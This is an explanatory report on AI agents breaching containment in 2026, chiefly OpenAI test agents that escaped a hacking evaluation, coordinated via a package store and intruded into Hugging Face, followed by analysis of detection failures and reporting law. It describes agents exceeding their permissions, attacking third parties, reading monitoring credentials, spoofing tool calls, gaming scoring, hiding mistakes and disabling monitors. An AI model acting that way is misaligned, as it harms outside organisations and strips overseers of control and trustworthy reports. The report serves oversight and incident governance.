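# Reporting and auditing AI containment breaches: what developers disclose and what outsiders can check

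## Containment breaches and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A containment breach occurs when an AI agent acts on computer systems outside the environment its developer or tester intended for it. An agent here is an AI model running in a loop that lets it use tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Several breaches came to light in the summer of 2026, most of them from tests of models' hacking ability. After each one, somebody had to work out what the agents had done, tell the owners of the systems they had reached, and publish an account that others had some way to check.

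The containment breach with the fullest public record dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups have all written about it, and their accounts overlap enough to compare.

### Sandboxes, records and safeguards

Developers run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other agents, internal systems and the internet. The isolation is rarely total, because an agent that writes software needs to install packages and some tasks require web pages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that some workloads ran with no internet access, while others had limited access to web content or packages. Each permitted connection is also a possible way out, so anyone judging a sandbox needs to know which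 connections it allows as well as which it blocks.

Every run produces a transcript, the record of the agent's instructions, actions, tool outputs and sometimes its reasoning. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it acts. Investigators rely heavily on it because it is the closest thing they have to a statement of the model's purpose, though it may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour. A monitor is a system, often another model, that reads agents' actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them.

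Developers run cybersecurity evaluations with some of the usual protections switched off, because they want to know the most a model can do before deciding what protections it needs for release. Public models sit behind classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with hacking, so a test with the classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark at the centre of the July incident, reports that with OpenAI's default filters on, 88.2% of GPT-5.5's runs ended before the agent had used a single tool, and the rest never got beyond reconnaissance. With the filters off, the same model solved 120 of 898 tasks.

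That argument covers classifiers and training a model to refuse less, since both change the score. It does not obviously cover monitors that only alert a human, since they do not change the score. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations either. Anyone who writes that "safeguards were off" should therefore name each safeguard and explain why it was absent.

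### Broken barriers, open connections and near misses

Some agents escape by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines them, and the Hugging Face incident began that way. OpenAI had described another escape the day before it announced the Hugging Face incident. It had paused a pre-release model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

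In other cases the agent has no barrier to break. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model Claude was asked to break into a fictional machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because Anthropic and its evaluation partner (an outside body that builds or runs tests of a developer's models) had misunderstood each other. When Claude's search led it to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

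The difference matters for assigning responsibility, because a broken barrier is evidence about what the model can and will do to finish a task, while an open connection is mainly evidence about the people who set up the test. Even then, the agent's conduct once outside still needs an explanation. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. This test fits neither description well, because the model exceeded its permissions, and no network setting enforced that limit.

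A near miss is an attempt that fails, or one that works but happens to lead nowhere. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to make an internal service fetch outside material for it. In July, another agent planted a doctored copy of a trusted test image in a shared cache to try to get its target machine to load it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. Planting the image was arguably a breach in itself, since the agent had altered a system it was only supposed to download from. The near miss was the takeover that could have followed. Near misses are worth recording even when they cause no harm, because the general method that failed on 8 May worked for other agents by 26 May.

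### The incident of July 2026

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must produce a working attack. To prove success, the agent must capture a flag, a secret string that it can read only after running code with privileges it should not have. Wang and colleagues built the tasks from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. They also had a second model read each successful transcript to check that the agent had used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw.

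Some of the benchmark's tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw can become an attack and the benchmark doesn't include a worked solution for every task. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attribute to the benchmark's creators a higher estimate, that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) The two figures could both be right, because OpenAI's version of the test left out the check on method. A task that was impossible through its assigned flaw could therefore still count as solved if an agent found the flag another way. The 198 unsolved tasks were important in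 what followed, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among them.

OpenAI's sandboxes for this test had no direct internet access. To let agents install software, the company gave them a package store, an internal copy of JFrog's commercial product Artifactory. The store could reach the internet to collect packages, and agents in separate sandboxes all used the same one.

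During training runs in May, agents started leaving files in the store as notes for one another. The first, on 12 May, asked for a missing file. By 26 May some agents had made the store pass their requests on to the internet, and on 26 June agents gained administrator rights over it. Their traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff found and closed a security hole and rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response had not understood what the notes meant, although another OpenAI team had seen some of the activity in late May.

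Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt store just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon they were exchanging messages again, this time through folder names. That evening, an agent that had judged its task impossible asked for ideas in a part of the store that became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there.

On 9 July, agents took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a more convenient base for reaching the internet. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and shared them on the board. The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material related to ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored.

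The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Before 05:00 UTC, a malicious dataset uploaded by one agent caused a production server to return its confidential settings, including credentials. Shortly after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

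At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the outside investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but thought an external process had probably killed the runs. The board went quieter, but the intrusion continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents copied Hugging Face source code in the first hour of 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

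By then, agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This activity set off an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI connected it to the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion on 21 July, in the first of several accounts.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The reference to "thousands" of collaborating agents in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* is imprecise. The attackers were more than half of the agents on the board, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent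 of the total. Some of the agents that found the board declined to take part. The board count is probably close to complete, since well over 95% of a random sample of messages traced back to known transcripts, but it excludes the smaller channels that agents used elsewhere.

The attacking agents ran on two models. About 95% used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. OpenAI called this model Internal Model 1 (IM1) in its August post, and Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", in their report. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) described the model as pre-release, and a week later added that it had never intended to release the model publicly. The other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but ran here without its classifiers. One Sol agent repeated the central exploit on a different Hugging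 Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

### Who can write about a breach, and what they can see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published first, on 16 July. From more than 17,000 events logged on its own machines, Hugging Face could tell which internal datasets and credentials the intruder had reached, and that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but not whose system it was. It thought the system might be using a commercial model tricked out of its restrictions or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. It did not consider a developer's own safety test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, fairly calls this perspective "the victim's view".

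The developer has the most information about a breach, including the transcripts, the prompts, the sandbox settings and the model's training history. Only OpenAI could reveal that the intruding agents were being evaluated. But it still needed information from Hugging Face to complete its account. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic found a fourth incident only after it had published the first three. A developer that reports a breach is also describing its own failure, and it decides much of what the report includes.

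An evaluation partner knows the machines and network on which it ran the test, sometimes better than the developer does. In Anthropic's three July incidents, the decisive fact was that the internet was reachable from the partner's environment. A partner usually cannot see how the developer trained the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran its own test, published its own report of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August. The Hugging Face case had no evaluation partner because OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure.

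Software vendors can add narrower evidence. They can confirm that a flaw existed and whether it was new, but they may not know who used it on a customer's private copy of the software. JFrog, for example, published information about the flaws in its package store, and Willison (2026) pointed on his weblog to the company's release notes, which list eight separate vulnerabilities.

Outside investigators see what the developer agrees to show them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the raw chain of thought, and a copy of the main message board. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. Their scope excluded the May training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did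 and wrote between 7 and 13 July, but very little evidence of whether the sandbox was reasonable.

Regulators and prosecutors start without any logs. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July, when it still believed the intruder was a hostile attacker. What officials learn after that depends on what the companies file and what the law lets officials demand. But only legal powers can give outsiders access to a developer's records without the developer's consent.

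## Detecting a breach and searching the logs for others

OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' behaviour on three occasions before the alert that led them to the Hugging Face intrusion. Almost everything outsiders know about those occasions comes from OpenAI, because the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover how well the company investigated. But OpenAI's timeline is precise enough for outsiders to work out how long each delay lasted and what else staff could have done.

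### The signals OpenAI saw

Agents first relayed a request to the internet through the package store at 18:24 UTC on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team asked for the runs to stop or asked security staff to close the route.

The delay also mattered because these agents were in training. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, and OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the July attack while the board and the internet route were both available. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with one another, rose sharply in one of the training runs that contributed to that model. Stopping the runs in May might have changed how the model behaved in July.

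On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a methodical check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported this advice near the top of the story.

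This is the hardest to defend of the decisions OpenAI has described, because the responders had largely diagnosed the problem correctly. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons, but a plausible one is that a port sweep looks normal in a test of hacking ability. METR (2026) had a similar problem with a human intruder, who stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR's staff missed the intrusion partly because heavy usage and strange errors are routine for an organisation that tests models.

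If OpenAI had paused the run on 27 June, it would have lost some computing time and delayed the result. The run continued, and by 29 June agents were running their own code on the store. The alert also complicates OpenAI's explanation that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days before those leaders took charge, so the monitoring tool had worked but the information did not reach the people who needed it.

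The store went down late on 4 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, almost nine days after agents became administrators. By then they had strong evidence of a takeover, including an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

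Staff repaired the faulty software quickly, but they could have kept the evaluations off until somebody had read the agents' notes, which were presumably still in the preserved storage. By 26 June, agents were explaining to one another on the board how to reach the internet through the store. Anyone who read those messages would have known that closing the route to administrator rights was not enough.

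OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. The company could have restarted with a few closely monitored runs, or cut the store's outside connection for the hacking tests and supplied the necessary packages in advance. It could also have had a model try, under supervision, to break out of the repaired environment, as Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to do.

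Another opportunity came on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's account of those days does not mention searching its evaluation logs for traffic to Hugging Face. The connection is much easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI was one of the few organisations running large numbers of agents instructed to hack.

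The alert that finally worked came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests made with the package store's identity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors: staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false should pause the activity. A similar rule on 19 July could have stopped the runs before the agents read the secrets.

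| What agents did | When (UTC) | Time until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Left the first message in the package store | 12 May, 17:06 | 67 days 19 hours |
| First reached the internet through the store | 26 May, 18:24 | 53 days 18 hours |
| Became administrators of the store | 26 June, 20:15 | 22 days 16 hours |
| Reached the internet through the rebuilt store | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours |
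| Obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Ran a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 7 days 20 hours |

An incident report that gives a "time to detection" needs to define when the interval starts and ends. Eleven and a half days is a fair figure for the July episode, but it excludes the internet access that a team had already seen in May. The end point is also debatable, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

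### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic had received no alert when it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. It had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

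In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had already described a systematic review of 6,390 transcripts from its own tests, which found faulty tools and other problems, and it encouraged other testers to do the same. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 47%.

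The July search was meant to cover every cyber evaluation run in which Claude could have reached the internet. To get through the volume quickly, Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside investigation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

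Readers of a published report can easily overlook this kind of miss. Anthropic accurately reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs, which sounds exhaustive, but readers couldn't tell how many other runs it should have reviewed. A more useful report would also say how the developer chose the runs and which evaluations, partners and dates it left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start to do part of a job). An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the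 four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

That wording does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic had already found some. In a separate scan of recent internal evaluations, it found that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes, though no outside system was compromised.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only 47% of breaches would still find all four about one time in twenty. All four also happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the wider search. A different kind of breach might be much harder to find.

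### How much a search can miss

A two-stage search can miss a breach at either stage. The initial scan would miss one if the transcript contained nothing that looked like an outside address. In the later review, the model reading the transcript might accept an agent's mistaken account. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the most serious of the four incidents, the monitor accepted the agent's claim that everything around it was simulated.

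Anthropic's summary of the search gives the number of transcripts flagged and the number of incidents found, but no estimate of how many breaches the scan missed. A developer could estimate that number by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag. The example below shows the arithmetic, using Anthropic's totals and an invented sample.

Suppose reviewers draw 10,000 transcripts at random from the 472 million unflagged ones, read them all and find no breach. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contained a breach, the chance of drawing 10,000 clean ones would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.03% of the unflagged transcripts contain a breach, but that could still be about 140,000 transcripts. Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to approximate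 this upper limit on the share.

| Transcripts read, with no breach found | 95% upper bound on the share missed | Upper bound in transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 14,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,400 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could well be zero. The four known incidents involved only seven runs in all, so reviewers need to check whether the scan missed even a handful of breaches, which would take an impractical amount of random reading. If ten of the unflagged transcripts contained breaches, reviewers would have to read about 122 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every breach they read.

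A random sample that turns up no breaches can still show that a filter is not badly broken. To look for a few rare cases, a developer would do better to read every run from any environment found to have had an open connection. It can also add transcripts of known breaches to the set under review and count how many each stage catches. Network logs offer a separate check, because they can record a connection even when the transcript does not show one. Anthropic listed network logs among the records that it and its partner could have reviewed more thoroughly.

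### OpenAI's wider review and METR's scan

OpenAI has been searching a larger set of records, more slowly. For its August report, it ran chain-of-thought monitors over millions of past training and evaluation runs, after adjusting the monitors to catch more of the behaviour seen in July. The adjustment helps find more of that behaviour, but it helps less with finding kinds of breach nobody has thought of yet.

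OpenAI's investigation found activity several weeks earlier than previously known. An agent had written a file to the package store as early as 20 April. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July, agents doing unrelated work had used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face through other people's accounts without permission. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two incidents are connected.

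On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it declined to say when, or whether the images identified real people. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity, according to two people briefed on the matter. In August, OpenAI had written that the July incident had no impact on customer data. That is consistent with the September disclosure if the images leaked on another occasion, but nobody outside the company can check this without a date.

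By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the company was then searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months. The Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe case it had found. OpenAI described some of the cases as models using internet access in unintended ways, so the number of notifications is not a count of break-ins.

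Fortune (2026) reported in early September that outside researchers had found agents' traces on more websites, including a chemistry wiki. Irregular, the evaluation partner in Anthropic's incidents, was auditing its own test environment after an OpenAI model got out through a misconfiguration there. According to OpenAI, Irregular had mentioned related incidents involving other developers. When one developer finds a breach in a shared test environment, all the developers who use it have reason to search their logs for others.

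METR, which also runs its own evaluations, wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of them had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties and that a more detailed update would follow soon. This is mildly reassuring at best, because METR mentioned the scan only briefly, in a post about human attackers, and did not say how many transcripts it covered or how it chose them. Anthropic initially missed its fourth incident because of a gap in how it chose transcripts.

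## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and by when

Once a developer has found a breach, it has to work out whether any law requires it to tell the authorities. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law probably didn't require developers to report most of the 2026 breaches. The state's law on reporting AI incidents mostly defines them by deaths, injuries and enormous losses, and nobody has reported any of these from the breaches.

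### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. The model does not have to be on sale, so a large enough research model counts. The enacted text, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

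1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm follows.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it happens in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

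A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share value does not.

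A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The enacted law counts the 15 days from discovery, although a committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes them as running from the incident. The difference matters when a breach is found in old logs. Anthropic found an April incident in July, when a 15-day deadline counted from the incident would already have passed.

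The report can be very short. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Act does not require the form to identify whose systems the agent reached, nor does it require the developer to notify the owners of those systems. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require the developer to notify them.

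These reports are exempt from California's public-records law because, according to the legislature, releasing them could endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information.

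Only the attorney general can sue over a missed report, for up to $1 million per violation. That penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the Act if they don't.

Officials can also learn of a breach without an incident report from the developer. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Members of the public can report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Employees who handle catastrophic risks are protected from retaliation if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from such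 a risk.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 breaches. Its list of critical safety incidents, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), matches California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has.

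The second of those starting points should make it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the intrusion qualified, a 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on 23 July, and California's deadline on 4 August. A developer under the New York law would benefit from recording when its staff first had grounds for suspicion, and what those grounds were.

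Reports in New York go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four categories of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. A system may cause the harm indirectly, but some harm must have occurred, so a near miss does not count.

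Sidhu and colleagues' deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, come from Article 73, which concerns high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The duty in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is more relevant to a company like OpenAI. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) point out in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the year's incidents, that this duty requires reports "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for meeting this requirement, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that the Act's own definition does not include.

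The Hugging Face intrusion could plausibly count as serious harm to property or, under the code, as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. Only a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

| Rule | Definition | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
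| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident (four events) | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same four events | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
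| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | Awareness of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | National market surveillance authorities | Confidentiality rules apply |

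### The Hugging Face incident under California's definition

The analysis of the two cases below depends on the models involved being large enough for SB 53 to cover them, which is likely. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The provisions on stolen weights and on loss of control can be ruled out, regardless of how much control OpenAI had lost over its agents, because both require a death or bodily injury and nobody has reported one.

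The provision on catastrophic risk is harder to apply. The agents' conduct fits two of the three behaviours in the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but it is unclear how much harm the provision requires. On a narrow reading, a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage materialises only when losses on that scale occur, and nothing published about Hugging Face's losses comes close. On a broad reading, the risk materialises once a model carries out such an attack, and any resulting harm is enough, because the provision refers to "harm" without setting a minimum. The Act supports the broad reading by instructing courts to interpret it liberally.

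The narrow reading still seems better, because the separate provision on loss of control requires a death or injury. The legislature would have had little reason to include that requirement if any harm from a model that evades control were enough.

The best argument for a duty to report is the provision on deception, which has several parts. The first requires that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive, but on 19 July agents used the package store's identity on OpenAI's own systems and read credentials for a monitoring tool. Lemieux and Abouzeid also note METR's finding that agents tested tool-call spoofing in about 7% of transcripts. A prosecutor could call that deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool machines or the test's scorer, and that most of what they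 did was quite open in the logs.

The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI much. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or subvert its monitoring. OpenAI might still argue that a hacking test with the safeguards off encourages agents to hack whatever they can reach.

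The last part is whether the agents' conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, for which the Act gives no measure. In OpenAI's favour, the agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored, and they caused no catastrophe. But hundreds of them cooperated to gain administrator-level access at another company, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The same conduct against a hospital network could kill people. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, but a cautious developer would have filed, because the report is short and confidential, and the developer can amend it later.

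### The malicious package under California's definition

In the second case, during one of Anthropic's tests with an outside partner, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. SB 53 covers a developer's own models wherever a test takes place, so the partner's role would not have relieved Anthropic of any duty to report.

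No one was injured, which again rules out the provisions on weights and loss of control. As for the catastrophic-risk provision, the model did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the damage was far below the threshold, and the model hardly evaded Anthropic's control, since the internet connection was open.

The deception provision does not apply either, because the model's deception was not aimed at Anthropic or its monitoring. The model registered with PyPI using a disposable email service that the index had not blocked, and its package misled whoever installed it. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic reported no concealment by the model.

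The best contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's follow-up experiments, in which Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests the model changes what it discloses depending on its audience, which is a reason to distrust its explanations. But the experiments took place after the test and don't show that the model misled Anthropic during it.

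SB 53 probably did not require a report on the package, even though the legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the law.

### Whether nearly all the incidents fall outside the law

Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar conclusion about the whole year. They coded 18 incidents and found that nearly all appear to fall outside SB 53 as enacted. They do not decide whether any particular incident meets the thresholds, which they say needs a separate legal analysis.

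Their conclusion holds up fairly well, but mainly because of the requirements for injury or massive loss. They emphasise the limits on the deception provision, but its exception for evaluations is narrower than it first appears. Several of their incidents happened during training or internal use, outside any evaluation. In one, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and a monitor that covered 20% of samples caught this six weeks later. The exception would not excuse that incident, although it would be hard to show that the incident materially increased a catastrophic risk.

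A stronger candidate emerged after their survey stopped at the end of September. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in early October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents doing ordinary internal work are not in an evaluation, and switching off a monitor plainly subverts it. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on whether any agent actually suppressed alerts or disabled monitoring, whether it used deception, and how dangerous the result was.

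No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California. That is weak evidence that none has, because the law keeps the reports confidential and developers do not have to announce them. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027. If the summary includes a total, readers will learn whether the Office reviewed any incidents, but the law requires the Office to anonymize the details.

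### Pledges and when they become binding

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 breaches comes from accounts that companies chose to publish. Pledges such as the White House accord on outside evaluators are also voluntary. Breaking one may embarrass a company, but a pledge alone gives regulators no deadline to enforce.

In California, however, a pledge can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that writes a promise about outside evaluators into its framework can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The same would apply to OpenAI's new rule about pausing activity after an unresolved alert if the rule were in its framework. Anyone judging a promise made after a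 breach should therefore check whether it appears in the framework or only in a blog post.

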